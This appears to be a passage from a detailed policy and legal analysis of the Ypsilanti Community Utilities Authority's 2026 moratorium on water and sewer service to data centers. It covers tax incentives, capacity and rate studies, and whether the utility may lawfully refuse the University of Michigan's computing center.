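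Under the Michigan Strategic Fund's *Enterprise Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption Guidelines*, the developer, not the utility, certifies that capacity is available when it signs its certificate. The fund, which runs the program for the state, may not release information that identifies a particular data center, so YCUA can't learn from the fund whether a developer has certified that YCUA has capacity. The condition covers only drinking water, although YCUA has less unallocated capacity for sewage than for drinking water.

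The exemption's terms give some support to the board's finding that the incentives pressure utilities to commit capacity too early. A developer can claim the exemption on construction materials years before its data center opens, but it must repay all the tax with interest if the state revokes its certificate within ten years of issuing it. A cautious developer would want a will-serve letter before taking that risk. The pressure is not extreme, because the state will issue certificates until the end of 2029 and allows up to six years to meet the conditions, so a one-year pause by itself need not cause anyone to lose the exemption.

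The board didn't mention the municipal water condition. It mistakenly cited "amendments to the General Property Tax Act", but the 2024 acts changed the sales and use taxes. They deny the exemption from those taxes to a data center that takes a property tax break, unless every affected local government has approved the break by resolution.

The board also found that the incentives do "irreparable" harm to revenue for schools and local governments. There is a real loss to schools. Senate staff estimated that each $250 million project would cost at least $15 million in tax if all of its spending were taxable, and about 73% of sales tax revenue goes to the state's school fund. Another 10% goes to local governments across Michigan. Thor's $1 billion project could avoid at most about $60 million in tax on that initial spending, and less in practice because land and labor would not be taxable. It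 could save more later when it replaced its servers. (For Love of Water gives the total value of the exemptions as "up to $90 million", but the Senate staff wrote that it could exceed that amount.)

Whether local governments lose overall is much less clear. If a data center wouldn't have come to Michigan without the exemption, the state loses no revenue by granting it, and the local government gains property tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, expected $895 million in tax revenue from data centers in 2025, according to the white paper in YCUA's packet. U-M is different because public universities generally pay neither sales tax nor property tax. Ypsilanti Township may well gain little revenue from the U-M computing center, but that has almost nothing to do with the 2024 exemption.

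A water utility has one sound reason to discuss tax policy. If tax incentives are likely to bring many requests at once, a general pause is easier to justify than a review of one application. The board could have made that point in a sentence or two and supported it with a count of the inquiries it had received. The findings about school revenue are outside a utility's job, and they let U-M argue that the board was acting on something other than capacity.

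Under clause 3, the end of the moratorium depends only on the studies, so changes to the tax law wouldn't end it, despite its title. State Senator Jim Runestad planned a bill to repeal the tax exemptions, according to Ford's *Michigan Data Center Tax Breaks Could Be Repealed Under New State Legislation* (2026). The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5785* (2026), introduced the day before the township made its request, would add labor standards for construction and keep the municipal water condition.

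### How it compares with the township's request

Blackburn told the board that the township had passed a similar resolution "in all material aspects". According to Planet Detroit (2026), the township asked YCUA to complete its studies before committing to serve data centers or large computing facilities. The subjects it listed, including sewer capacity, environmental effects, emergency response and costs to customers, all appear in clause 3. The uncertainty about duration may also come from the township. Finch reported that it requested 12 months, while Meerschaert reported "at least a year".

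The tax argument matches what Winters, the township's attorney, told the trustees on April 15. An ungrammatical sentence in the preamble may be another sign of borrowing. It says that YCUA "needs to demonstrate" that its infrastructure can meet the demand, then continues "nor evidence demonstrating" that it can treat the wastewater safely. The "nor" suggests that an earlier version said there was no proof of either. Someone probably softened the first half and overlooked the second, since a utility would not want to say it had failed to show that its own system works.

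YCUA's resolution doesn't mention the issues that had most angered the township, which were nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, the risk of attack and the riverside site. It also leaves out the noise and light that residents raised on April 15. That was sensible, because a water and sewer utility shouldn't be judging any of these issues. The board's resolution also binds YCUA's own staff, whereas the township could only make a request.

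### Drafting choices for another utility

A utility can define the facilities it covers by type, as YCUA did, or by demand. A definition by type works from the first day and covers projects whose cooling design may still change, as U-M's did. But type is a poor guide to water use. The white paper cites research in which the water needed for the same amount of computing varied by a factor of 10,000. A threshold in gallons, like Tucson's, exempts small users. Almira Township's *Ordinance #26-01 of 2026* (2026), a Michigan moratorium, takes a third approach and expressly covers both "hyperscale and regular scale" data centers. This leaves less room for argument about size but also covers more harmless projects.

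What a threshold measures matters as much as its size. A Michigan Senate bill would deny water withdrawal permits to users that consume more than an average of 2 million gallons a day, counting only water that doesn't return to the system, according to Route Fifty's *Trio of Michigan Senate Democrats introduce policy to address data center water* (2025). If a utility used that test, Thor's project at 3 mgd would exceed the limit if it returned 20 or 30% of its water but pass if it returned 50%. A sewer utility would want the opposite result, because returned water takes up capacity at its plant. That is another reason for YCUA to set separate thresholds for water and sewage, and it could still require data centers, by name, to document both.

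A fixed end date gives applicants certainty, and the board must defend any extension in public, but the moratorium can expire before the consultants finish their studies. The city chose 365 days. Ypsilanti Township later chose 180 days for a moratorium on major electric infrastructure (Meerschaert, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township passes moratorium on new major electric infrastructure*). Marengo Township (2026), also in Michigan, adopted a one-year moratorium that its board can extend by resolution. In Washington State, a local land-use moratorium may last no longer than six months unless a work plan for related studies supports a longer period, as Kittitas County explains. A one-year limit, extendable only with a published work plan and a new vote, would have given YCUA nearly all the protection it has now.

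Marengo's ordinance also provides a waiver for landowners who would suffer "immediate and irreparable harm" from an extension. A utility needs some way to exempt a project that would use almost none of its capacity, and a written test is better than an improvised exception, even though waivers take staff time and each request could restart the local dispute. For a water utility, the natural test is engineering evidence that the project would stay below a set flow on its peak day.

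The findings should be about local conditions. Almira's board began with the fact that all its residents depend on groundwater. YCUA's board gave no figure for its own system, and the only water figure in its resolution is the national one of 5 million gallons a day. Blackburn could have supplied the amount of unallocated sewer capacity (4 to 5 million gallons a day), the age of the 2018 wastewater plan, and the number of inquiries from data centers. Complaints about state tax policy could have gone to Lansing in a separate resolution.

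## Carrying out the promised studies

YCUA must finish six analyses before the moratorium can end. Its board chose *Cooling the Cloud*, the white paper from the American Water Works Association (AWWA), as the model for them. The white paper recommends early planning rather than a moratorium, and it only briefly covers sewage treatment, the main worry in Ypsilanti.

### AWWA's advice

The AWWA white paper lists eight things for utilities to consider: regional coordination, the water source, treatment capacity, pipes, effects on other customers, finances, alternatives and contingencies. It also suggests that utilities and developers exchange information, which the moratorium doesn't prevent. The utility would show the developer where its pipes run, how big they are and how much capacity is free. The developer would describe the data center's cooling system, its average and peak demand, its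 opening date and how quickly the data center will grow to full size.

The six analyses cover most of AWWA's list but leave out regional coordination and alternatives. Leaving out alternatives could distort the results, since engineers might find that a data center with evaporative cooling would overload a sewer and never check whether the sewer could handle one with dry cooling. The white paper also has a gap, because its item on treatment capacity covers drinking water and recycled water but not sewage, which it discusses mostly in passages on salt and temperature.

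AWWA doesn't recommend a moratorium in the white paper. It prefers that utilities settle these questions before anyone announces a data center, but says they can also do so after a decision to build. If a project needs more than the system can supply, it advises discussing changes with the developer. One of its examples of good planning is Aurora, Colorado, where the utility has a permanent standard for large users. Aurora's thresholds range from 500 to 3,000 gallons per acre per day, depending on how much of the water the city can recover. U-M's 500,000 gallons a day on 144 acres would come to about 3,500 gallons per acre, above the highest threshold, though a limit set for an arid city doesn't justify refusing service near the Great Lakes.

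YCUA's resolution makes the white paper's advice sound firmer than it is by presenting "high-impact customers" as part of the paper's conclusion. The phrase appears in AWWA's press release announcing the paper (AWWA, 2025), not in the conclusion. AWWA has since called for "faster, more adaptive planning and coordination" in *Helping utilities navigate data center growth* (2025). WaterWorld's *Water utilities urged to plan early* reports that speakers at AWWA's 2026 conference encouraged utilities to take a more proactive role.

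A pause could still be justified. Even at U-M, Sarah Mills, who directs the Center for EmPowering Communities, told Bridge Michigan that it is "rational" for local officials to evaluate whether they can serve new customers. The dispute is over whether YCUA had to stop making commitments during the evaluation.

### Uncertain demand and the risk of overbuilding

The white paper's main forecasting example is Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the country. In 2020, county officials expected construction to slow after 2021 and forecast about 17 million square feet of new data centers for 2021 to 2030. Developers added about 20 million in four years. The county's forecast for the period is now 43 million, two and a half times the original. Even that may be too low, because it is based on applications the county has already received. Loudoun's water utility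 is separate from the county government, and AWWA says keeping up with this growth requires dedicated staff.

AWWA also warns that a utility could make the opposite mistake and build for demand that never arrives because operators switch to hardware or cooling that needs much less water. The utility would then be left with what AWWA calls stranded assets. Even estimates of past water use differ. One study put the water that American data centers consumed directly in 2018 roughly 80% below other estimates for that year.

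A utility can guard against both mistakes by designing upgrades early and building them in stages as customers sign contracts and pay. But a developer can sometimes finish a data center faster than a utility can plan, permit and build the pipes to serve it, so YCUA would need to know a project's opening date almost as much as its demand.

### What each analysis has to settle

The resolution lists the subjects of the analyses but doesn't specify what results would lead YCUA to serve or refuse a data center. The table suggests reasonable criteria. Where the last column describes a problem that time or money could fix, the utility should postpone service rather than refuse it permanently.

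| Analysis | Serve | Serve with conditions | Refuse or postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | Peak-day demand fits under the regional supplier's cap, with room for growth | It fits only with a peak-day limit or different cooling | The supplier won't raise the cap, and no change in design closes the gap |
| Wastewater | The plant and every sewer on the route can take the flow in a storm | The developer must enlarge a sewer, pretreat its discharge or hold it back in storms | The discharge would cause overflows or permit violations that no practical measure prevents |
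| Rates | The data center covers its costs even if it uses little water | It covers them only with an upfront payment or a guaranteed minimum | The developer rejects terms that protect other customers |
| Capital planning | The project needs no upgrades | The developer can pay for upgrades that YCUA can finish before opening day | YCUA can't build or finance the upgrades in time |
| Environment | The plant's discharge stays well within its limits | It stays within them if the operator limits salt or certain chemicals | It would break them despite treatment |
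| Emergency response | Homes, hospitals and hydrants keep their supply when equipment fails | They keep it only if the data center cuts its use on request | The data center can't cut its use, and others would lose service |

YCUA has to find out whether it could supply enough water to a data center on the hottest day, both now and after 20 years of growth. Engineers would use a hydraulic model, a computer simulation of the flow and pressure in each pipe hour by hour. They would check the model against field measurements, add the data center at its proposed site, and simulate the day of highest demand. Then they would repeat the simulation with a pump or supply connection out of service. They would need daily demand records, tank levels, pump data and the applicant's peak demand. Near the Great Lakes, drought is a problem mostly because people water their lawns more.

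AWWA suggests on-site storage to reduce peaks. A tank works well for a busy hour but much less well for a heat wave. In a five-day heat wave, a data center that needed 1.1 million gallons a day and could draw only 500,000 from the mains would use 3 million gallons of stored water.

**Wastewater.** John Ikeda of the Water Environment Federation told Bridge Michigan that "the primary question is whether they have sufficient capacity" while still meeting existing customers' needs. Engineers need flow records from storms as well as dry days to answer that. YCUA may already have many of these records. Its March 2026 minutes describe ten sewer meters used to bill other communities. Contractors maintain the meters, calibrate them with dye tests and analyze their data under three contracts, which the board extended that month for up to $348,423. If the meters keep hourly readings, engineers could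 also use them to study peak flows.

A sewer study can be a planning-level assessment, which compares estimated flows with the capacity of pipes and pumps, or it can include a dynamic model, which simulates a storm's water moving through the sewers and has to be calibrated with rainfall and flow records. In its *Request For Proposals (RFP)* for a 2026 sewer study, the City of Wausau, Wisconsin, asks for a "planning-level" assessment and expressly excludes calibrating a dynamic wet-weather model of the whole system. YCUA probably needs a dynamic model only for the sewers between each proposed site and the plant, and a planning-level assessment would do for the rest.

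The utility also promised to study whether its plant could treat the wastewater. To test this, a laboratory can mix blowdown from a similar data center with bacteria from the plant and measure whether the bacteria slow down. The study should also cover phosphorus. AWWA lists phosphates, which control corrosion, among the things data centers typically need in their incoming water. A cooling tower at 5 cycles of concentration would discharge them at about five times their original strength. A week after the moratorium vote, YCUA asked engineering firms for their qualifications to improve phosphorus removal at the plant, according to SamSearch (2026), a site that collects public contract notices. The wastewater study and the phosphorus project should share their data.

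For capital planning, the engineers would run the water and sewer models with and without the data center. Upgrades needed only with the data center are its responsibility, and those needed only without it are a cost of the existing system. The cost of upgrades needed in both cases has to be split. The Textile Road booster station, for example, already needs rehabilitation, so a developer should pay only for the extra pumping capacity its project requires. To divide these costs, YCUA needs construction estimates, the condition of its equipment and the applicant's schedule for reaching full size.

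**Environment.** The direct effect on the Lower Rouge River depends partly on dilution. The sewage plant averages about 21 million gallons a day (mgd). If blowdown were ten times as salty as the plant's other sewage, a deliberately harsh assumption, the U-M computing center's 0.1 mgd would raise the salt concentration in the plant's discharge by about 4%. If Thor used 3 mgd of water and returned 20% to the sewer, that 0.6 mgd would raise the concentration by 25%. An increase that large would warrant studying the river in dry weather, when it dilutes the discharge least.

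The review should also cover the extra electricity that dry cooling uses, a trade-off that the University of Michigan's *Data Center Guidebook* (2026) points out to local officials. Han and colleagues warn that this demand strains the power grid during summer peaks, and generating the electricity may use water elsewhere. A water utility should disclose these effects, but it has no obvious reason to refuse service because of them.

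**Emergency response.** YCUA needs to know which customers would lose water if a main broke or the power failed, and how quickly a data center could reduce its demand. That requires data on backup generators, tank storage and the minimum flow the data center needs to shut down safely. Engineers and operators can then work through each failure with the hydraulic model, and they should include failures that data centers cause. In Virginia, dozens of data centers switched to backup power at once after routine protective actions on the grid. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage and nearly caused widespread outages, according to the white paper. A utility could require a data center to store enough water for a safe shutdown and to stop drawing from the mains on request.

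### Rates, with a worked example

The rate analysis is meant to determine whether existing customers would pay more because of a data center. Consultants normally do a cost-of-service study. They separate the costs that depend on total water use from those that depend on peak demand or the number of customers, then assign each class of customer its share. A data center that uses most of its water on a few hot days should pay more per gallon than one with steady demand, because YCUA must keep capacity ready for it all year. For the analysis, consultants need the upgrade costs from the capital plan and a range of demand forecasts, including a very low one.

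The following numbers are invented. A utility borrows $13.6 million for bigger mains and pumps because a data center promises to buy 1 million gallons a day. At 4% interest over 20 years, the loan costs about $1 million a year. The utility plans to recover this with a surcharge of $2.74 per thousand gallons on the data center's water. But the operator switches to mostly dry cooling and buys only 200,000 gallons a day. The surcharge then brings in $200,000 a year, and the utility's other 25,000 accounts have to cover the remaining $800,000.

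| Arrangement | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year | Cost per other account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge, promised use | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Surcharge, 20% of promised use | $200,000 | $800,000 | $32 |
| 80% minimum payment, 20% of promised use | $800,000 | $200,000 | $8 |
| 100% minimum payment, 20% of promised use | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

A minimum-payment contract also needs an exit fee, whether it covers 80% or 100% of the promised capacity, because the utility would still owe about $11.1 million if the data center closed after five years. A letter of credit or similar security would protect the utility if the company that signed the contract had no other assets.

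The minimum charge should cover reserved capacity, with a separate price for each gallon used. Otherwise an operator who has already paid for 800,000 gallons a day has little reason to save any. Developers could also fairly object that the utility shouldn't collect twice for unused capacity it later sells to someone else. If the new mains also improve service for the neighbors, the neighbors should pay part of the cost.

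AWWA's white paper relies mainly on rates for separate customer classes and on connection charges that recover the full cost of serving a large user. AWWA warns cities against waiving these charges to attract data centers. In the example, an upfront charge of $13.6 million would remove the need for a loan, and other customers would owe nothing even if the data center never opened. The white paper doesn't discuss minimum-payment contracts.

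### The record from May to November 2026

There is no known request for proposals, consultant, cost, quarterly update or finding for the six analyses. The board scheduled seven regular meetings from May through November, and the packets or minutes may contain information that hasn't circulated more widely. YCUA's quarterly updates would have been due around July 22 and October 22. The phosphorus notice shows that YCUA was hiring engineers at the time, but for work other than the data center studies.

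The cost of the studies is also unknown, and the resolution sets no budget. YCUA's other contracts give only a rough sense of scale. In April, the board considered paying $89,500 just to design a water main replacement on part of one street, so six analyses with outside experts and peer review could plausibly cost several hundred thousand dollars.

It isn't clear who would pay for the studies. The resolution's capital planning clause requires data centers seeking service to bear "the costs", which could mean the upgrades, the analysis or both. No applicant can get approval during the moratorium, so none has much reason to pay for a study now. Existing customers may have to pay first and hope to recover the money later, which would be a small cross-subsidy of the kind the study is meant to prevent.

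YCUA has a practice it could adapt. When a church in the township built a water main, the developer deposited money with the utility, and the township engineer's bills were paid from that deposit. A data center could likewise deposit the cost of studying its own site, and YCUA could pay for the parts of the study that would help it plan for everyone.

### How the studies could fail

The most immediate danger is a late start. The signs are a missing scope of work, missed quarterly updates and no plan to collect storm data before spring, when YCUA's sewage flows tend to be high. The utility gave engineering firms seven weeks to respond to its phosphorus notice. If it has not yet requested proposals for the data center studies and does so at its December 16 meeting, responses would be due on February 3, 2027, under the same schedule. YCUA would then have 11 weeks to select engineers, complete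 the studies and have them peer reviewed before the moratorium's first 12 months end. It could shorten the work by starting with the pipes near the proposed sites and its existing meter data.

The studies could also stall for lack of applicant data. U-M's lawyer asked for "prompt processing" of its water requests, according to Bridge Michigan, but the university has since reopened its choice of cooling system. Without applicants' demand figures, consultants may use national ones, such as the resolution's 5 million gallons a day, or report a single forecast with no range. Minnesota tries to prevent this by requiring an evaluation before anyone applies for a project that would consume more than 100 million gallons a year. U-M's announced demand is about 183 million gallons a year.

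But YCUA doesn't have to wait for the university. Its engineers can calculate the largest water flow the system could supply and the largest wastewater flow it could accept at Textile Road, Willow Run and Thor's site, then compare later applications with those limits. AWWA similarly recommends that utilities identify areas that could support a data center.

A conclusion fixed in advance is the hardest failure to detect. Warning signs include a scope that covers only worst cases, tests that YCUA chooses after seeing the results, and reviewers with a stake in the answer. This is a concern in Ypsilanti because Meerschaert reported the township's request as an attempt to slow U-M's project, and the resolution already asserts that data centers will require treatment beyond the plant's design capacity. YCUA has also favored the opposite conclusion. WEMU reported that YCUA had seen only plans when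 it gave its reassurance about capacity in July 2025.

It would help if YCUA published the scope and the tests before the work begins and let U-M, Thor, the township and the other communities on the sewer system comment on both. YCUA should also keep the consultant and the peer reviewer separate. OHM Advisors, the firm that analyzes its sewage flows, knows the system and could start quickly, but it also designs water mains for YCUA and might get more work if the studies recommended upgrades. U-M's water experts know the subject well, but they work for an applicant. Both sides would find it easier to trust a reviewer from outside the region.

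## Whether a water utility may lawfully refuse service

U-M can build on Textile Road without the township's permission, but that doesn't by itself require YCUA to supply the building with water, because the right to use land and the right to utility service come from different parts of Michigan law. No court has ruled on YCUA's moratorium, and there seems to be no Michigan decision about a utility that paused service to data centers, so any prediction of how a lawsuit would end depends partly on analogies.

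### Why local zoning does not bind the university

Michigan's constitution gives U-M, Michigan State and Wayne State their own governing boards, each with "general supervision of its institution and the control and direction of all expenditures", according to FindLaw's *Michigan Constitution of 1963, Art. VIII, § 5* (1963). U-M's board, the Regents, has eight members elected to eight-year terms, according to the Michigan Legislature's *University of Michigan, Michigan State University, Wayne State University; controlling boards* (1963). The whole state elects them, so Ypsilanti Township's residents have very little say in who they are.

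Courts have long protected this independence, even against the Legislature. The Michigan Attorney General traces the principle to two U-M cases from the 1890s, *Weinberg v. Regents* and *Sterling v. Regents*. In *Sterling*, the Michigan Supreme Court refused to enforce the Legislature's order that the Regents move a medical college from Ann Arbor to Detroit. Townships get their zoning power from the Legislature, so a township is unlikely to be able to dictate where the Regents build if the Legislature couldn't.

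Michigan State University Extension's guide for local officials, *Restrictions on Zoning Authority* (2002, last revised March 2026), says that one public body must normally obey another's zoning unless a statute shows that the Legislature meant to exempt it. The guide lists certain public universities as exempt, citing the constitution and the University of Michigan Act (MCL 390.5), among other laws. In *Authorities Having Jurisdiction and Construction Inspections*, Michigan State University claims exemption from both zoning and building ordinances. A university's own policy is weak evidence of its legal rights, but Ypsilanti Township also concedes that U-M is exempt from township zoning.

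The exemption belongs to U-M and doesn't depend on Los Alamos. According to the Extension guide, local governments can't regulate federal activities on federal land, but they can regulate a privately owned building that the federal government leases. A private developer with Los Alamos as its tenant would probably have needed township approval.

The Regents are not exempt from every law. State universities remain part of state government and must obey laws that protect public health, safety and welfare, the Michigan Attorney General has advised. These opinions don't bind judges, but they rest on court decisions:

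- In 1973 the Michigan Supreme Court held that U-M employees could organize under the state's public-sector labor law, as another opinion by the Michigan Attorney General notes.
- Two lower courts freed a student recreation project from the state's prevailing-wage law, and the Michigan Supreme Court reversed them in *Western Michigan University Bd. of Control v. State* (1997).
- In a dispute over the choice of a university president, the court applied the Open Meetings Act only to the formal meeting at which the trustees voted, according to an appeals opinion published by Michigan Courts (2017).

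In a dispute over the state building code, a trial court ordered Northern Michigan University to obey a stop-construction order. The university appealed, and the Michigan Court of Appeals decided the case in *Marquette County v. Board of Control of Northern Michigan University* (1981). The Extension guide cites that decision as one of its authorities for the zoning exemption.

The Legislature passed all these laws, and they all apply well beyond universities. Eric Lupher, president of the nonpartisan Citizens Research Council of Michigan, sees no reason why the state couldn't also regulate how a university uses land. He told The Detroit News, in an article that Government Technology republished as *Michigan Revisits University Land Rights Over UM Data Center*, that the constitution doesn't address how universities and local governments should deal with each other. He thinks its drafters were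 mainly protecting academic decisions, such as which degrees to offer.

Three Democratic lawmakers have proposed a constitutional amendment, which suggests they doubt that an ordinary statute would be enough. The amendment would need approval from two-thirds of each chamber and then from voters statewide. It would cover only property that U-M acquires after January 1, 2027, according to MLive's *Lawmakers aim to force University of Michigan to follow local zoning rules* (2026). It would therefore not apply to the Textile Road land, which U-M finished buying in March 2026.

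### Whether the exemption entitles U-M to water

U-M's constitutional status probably does not entitle it to water service from YCUA. The constitution gives the Regents control of the university and its money, but it doesn't oblige another public body to sell them anything, and U-M is a customer when it asks YCUA for water. If YCUA paused service to every applicant above a certain flow because its pumps were at capacity, U-M could hardly claim that its constitutional status put it ahead of the others.

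U-M's better argument is that a township shouldn't be able to use a utility to get the veto it lacks under zoning law. A judge might well accept that if the evidence showed that YCUA's purpose was to stop the building. But a private developer could make nearly the same argument, so it depends much more on a utility's power to refuse service than on anything special about universities.

The utility's veto is also incomplete, because U-M might be able to draw water from wells instead. State law bars local governments from regulating wells that take more than an average of 100,000 gallons a day (MCL 324.32726), according to the Extension guide. U-M's 500,000 gallons a day would be well above that, so only the state could regulate the withdrawal. Finding another way to dispose of the sewage would probably be harder, which is one reason the sewer half of the moratorium is important.

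### YCUA's powers under Act 233

Act 233 of 1955 (MCL 124.281 to 124.294) lets municipalities create an authority as a separate public corporation. The authority can own, improve, extend and operate water and sewer systems, sign contracts with its founding municipalities and other communities, and borrow money. It also has the incidental powers needed to do these things. Deciding when to extend a main, or whether a sewer can take more flow, is plainly part of operating a system.

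Act 233 has no express provision for moratoriums. YCUA's draft resolution cites the act only as the law that established the utility, and it cites no statute, contract or service rule that allows YCUA to suspend new commitments. The omission probably doesn't invalidate the moratorium, because a utility that can approve service must have some power to postpone approval. But an implied power extends only as far as its purpose. YCUA can use it to protect pipes, treatment and customers' bills, but Act 233 gives the utility no power to decide whether nuclear weapons research belongs in Ypsilanti.

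The Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates private utilities, has no general authority over municipally owned ones (MCL 460.6). U-M would therefore have to go to court, where it could ask for a declaration that the moratorium is invalid or for a writ of mandamus, which orders a public body to perform a duty. A court grants that writ only if the duty is clear, and Michigan law on this subject is not very clear.

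### The duty to serve

The duty to serve comes mostly from court decisions, not statutes. A customer usually can't choose another water company, so courts have required utilities to serve everyone in their territory on reasonable and equal terms. A utility can still refuse an applicant if it lacks capacity or the applicant won't pay for a necessary extension. It can also treat customers differently if they impose different costs.

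Michigan has related statutes, but they don't settle whether a water utility may refuse service. The Public Health Code (MCL 333.12751 to 333.12758) lets local governments require property owners to connect their buildings to a nearby public sewer, but only if the sewer is available. Part 41 of the state's environmental code (MCL 324.4101 and following) regulates the construction of sewer systems, including extensions. Neither law sets a deadline for answering an applicant with an unusually large load.

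Courts in other states have dealt with closer cases, which a Michigan judge could consider but wouldn't have to follow. In *Robinson v. City of Boulder* (1976), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled against a city that had refused water and sewer service because a housing project conflicted with its growth plans. The court held that the city was acting as a public utility in that area and needed a reason related to running a utility to refuse service. U-M's lawyer makes essentially this argument about YCUA.

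*Swanson v. Marin Municipal Water District* (1976) is more favorable to YCUA. In that case, a California appeals court upheld a moratorium on new water connections, ruling that the district could act on a threatened shortage before it ran out of water. However, the district was acting under a state law on water emergencies and had evidence that demand was catching up with supply, while YCUA's board had an old plan and a suspicion about its sewers.

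In *Lockary v. Kayfetz* (1990), landowners in Bolinas, California, argued that a long-running ban on new water hookups was really a way to stop growth. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let them pursue part of their case because the evidence conflicted on whether there was a water shortage. If a Michigan judge took the same approach, YCUA would have to produce its flow records and defend them.

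The duty to serve is probably strongest for U-M, whose land is in one of the two communities that founded YCUA. Thor's position is more complicated because Augusta Township gets its service by contract. If that contract reserves enough sewage capacity for Augusta to cover Thor's project, Augusta might have a claim for breach of contract, separate from any claim of Thor's. If Augusta has no unused capacity, YCUA could more easily tell both Augusta and Thor to wait.

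### The university's letter and the replies

In a letter U-M sent before the April 22 vote, Charles Denton, a lawyer from Grand Rapids, told YCUA that the university expected "prompt processing" of its water requests. According to Bridge Michigan, he wrote that state law allows limits on service only to protect water quality or because of documented capacity constraints, and that YCUA had neither reason.

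404 Media quotes a broader test from U-M's letter, which would allow a moratorium for "documented capacity constraints, public health issues, or genuine financing challenges". If both outlets were quoting the same letter, as seems likely, U-M conceded that financing problems can be a lawful reason for a moratorium. That helps YCUA, because one purpose of its studies is to determine whether existing customers would have to pay for a data center's upgrades. YCUA would still have to show that the problem is "genuine". In 2025 Sean Knapp, its director of service operations, said adding the center would help reduce overall costs, and U-M used that position against the utility in the letter.

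In the letter, U-M also called the moratorium "pretextual", meaning that the stated reason hid another one. It objected that YCUA had singled out data centers "by label rather than by utility impact", and that other customers could keep connecting to available capacity while U-M waited for "undefined studies". 404 Media reports that the university cited precedents, but neither outlet names them.

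U-M's request was fairly modest. The university wanted YCUA to reject a moratorium on one industry and to judge applications for service through its existing permitting and technical review. That process could still end in a refusal, or in an offer of service with expensive conditions.

Blackburn declined to discuss possible litigation, but he told 404 Media that YCUA had "acted lawfully and in accordance with industry best practices". Best practices are a weak legal defense here because the water industry's own white paper doesn't recommend a moratorium. He gave Bridge Michigan a better answer when he said the pause protects the "capacity, integrity, and long-term sustainability of the system". That is a legitimate purpose for a utility, but it doesn't explain why YCUA couldn't have reviewed U-M's request while it did the studies.

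Winters, the township's attorney, said the state's tax break invited "every hyperscale data center in this country to come to Michigan". This is the best reply to Denton's point about capacity, because a utility that expects several applications has to consider their combined load.

Paul Corliss, a U-M spokesman, accused local officials of trying to "block the use of existing surplus water capacity". He was right that there is a surplus of drinking water, but the utility was mostly concerned about sewage.

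### How the evidence might look in court

U-M's best evidence is that its computing center would take at most 5 or 6% of YCUA's unallocated sewage capacity. YCUA's board would have trouble proving that it acted on a documented shortage, because its resolution contains no capacity figure.

But Denton overstated his case. His letter relied on Blackburn's 2025 confirmation that YCUA could supply 200,000 gallons a day. Two months before the letter, Ceccio had announced that the center would eventually use 500,000 gallons a day, so YCUA had confirmed supply for only 40% of the load U-M was planning. The letter's capacity figure also covers only drinking water.

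The age of YCUA's 2018 wastewater plan is a good reason to do studies but a weaker reason to stop processing applications, because the plan was already seven years old when YCUA told the public in July 2025 that the center probably wouldn't strain the water system. After that, the announced demand grew, more developers called, and local opposition increased. U-M would no doubt argue that the opposition was the real reason for the moratorium.

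The resolution does not mention U-M or nuclear weapons, and that neutrality helps YCUA somewhat. Data centers are also a reasonable group for a utility to study, because their demand is hard to predict. If U-M or Thor brought an ordinary equal-protection claim, YCUA would need to show only a rational connection between the moratorium and a legitimate purpose, and it probably could. The duty to serve may require a closer connection, which is hard to show because the moratorium covers even dry-cooled data centers.

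A limit of about a year is also defensible, at least by analogy with zoning. Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026) reports that a zoning moratorium must be reasonable given the time and research the new rules require, and that courts have generally accepted six months to a year. YCUA's open end date is harder to defend, and dated proof of progress would be among its best evidence. Soon after the vote, Blackburn said his staff were preparing a request for proposals for the studies. According to the township, YCUA has also set up a web page for quarterly updates and public notices. If it reached April 2027 without having hired anyone to do the studies, a judge could reasonably treat an extension as a refusal.

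The evidence of pretext is stronger against the township than against YCUA. On March 31, 2026, the township's trustees opposed a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township because of its nuclear work. A week later they were preparing further action against the project, as Finch (2026) reported in *Ypsilanti Township Plans More Action Against Proposed Los Alamos Facility*. They asked for the water moratorium eight days after that. On its web page, the township concedes that zoning doesn't bind U-M and then promises to use "every available tool to push back". U-M's lawyer could cite that statement in court as evidence of pretext.

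YCUA is a separate public body, though, and the township's motives aren't automatically its own. To show that YCUA shared them, U-M would point out that Blackburn recommended a nearly identical resolution a day after the township's vote. YCUA could answer that it had its own inquiries from developers and its own outdated plan, and that the city's appointees also voted for the pause.

If U-M proved that the aim was to stop weapons research, YCUA might face a federal claim as well. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state workers' compensation law because it singled out the federal government and its contractors at the Hanford nuclear site. Los Alamos, which a contractor runs for the federal government, or the Justice Department might argue that a pause aimed at the lab's work also discriminates. Neither published account of Denton's letter mentions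 this theory, and YCUA's neutral wording makes it hard to use. The risk of such a claim is a good reason for a utility to leave nuclear policy out of its resolutions.

Two of the commissioners, Stumbo and Peterson, also sit on the township's board. U-M could cite this as further evidence of motive, but it probably isn't a separate ground for overturning the vote. Michigan's law on incompatible public offices (MCL 15.181 to 15.185) applies when holding two offices makes one subordinate to the other, makes one supervise the other, or results in a breach of duty. In *Macomb County Prosecutor v. Murphy* (2001), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a potential breach isn't enough.

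Still, both could have abstained with little effect on the result, since the other three commissioners are a majority of the five-member board and could have passed the moratorium themselves. On March 25, Peterson abstained from a vote on a legal settlement, according to YCUA's minutes, which don't include her reason.

The findings about state tax policy support U-M's claim that the moratorium was "unrelated to any documented utility or public health needs". YCUA could ask the court to ignore those findings and look only at capacity.

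On this evidence, U-M would probably win an order requiring YCUA to process its application if it first specified its cooling system and peak load. It probably wouldn't win an order for immediate service, because the pipes and pump stations near its site still need checking. YCUA would have a better chance of defending the pause against developers whose projects are large or undefined. Judges may also give the utility more leeway than this suggests. In *City of Novi v. Detroit* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court presumed that a municipal utility's water rates were reasonable, and YCUA would surely ask for similar deference on capacity.

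### No known lawsuit over the water moratorium

U-M doesn't appear to have carried out its threat. In August 2026, 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* described only a threat of legal action, and U-M declined to comment. The township's list of press coverage, which runs to November 20, includes no report of a suit against YCUA. Samilton (2026), in *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township*, reports that the township was by then promising to sue, after the Regents approved the center's construction. An unreported filing by U-M is possible but unlikely, given how closely local journalists have followed the dispute.

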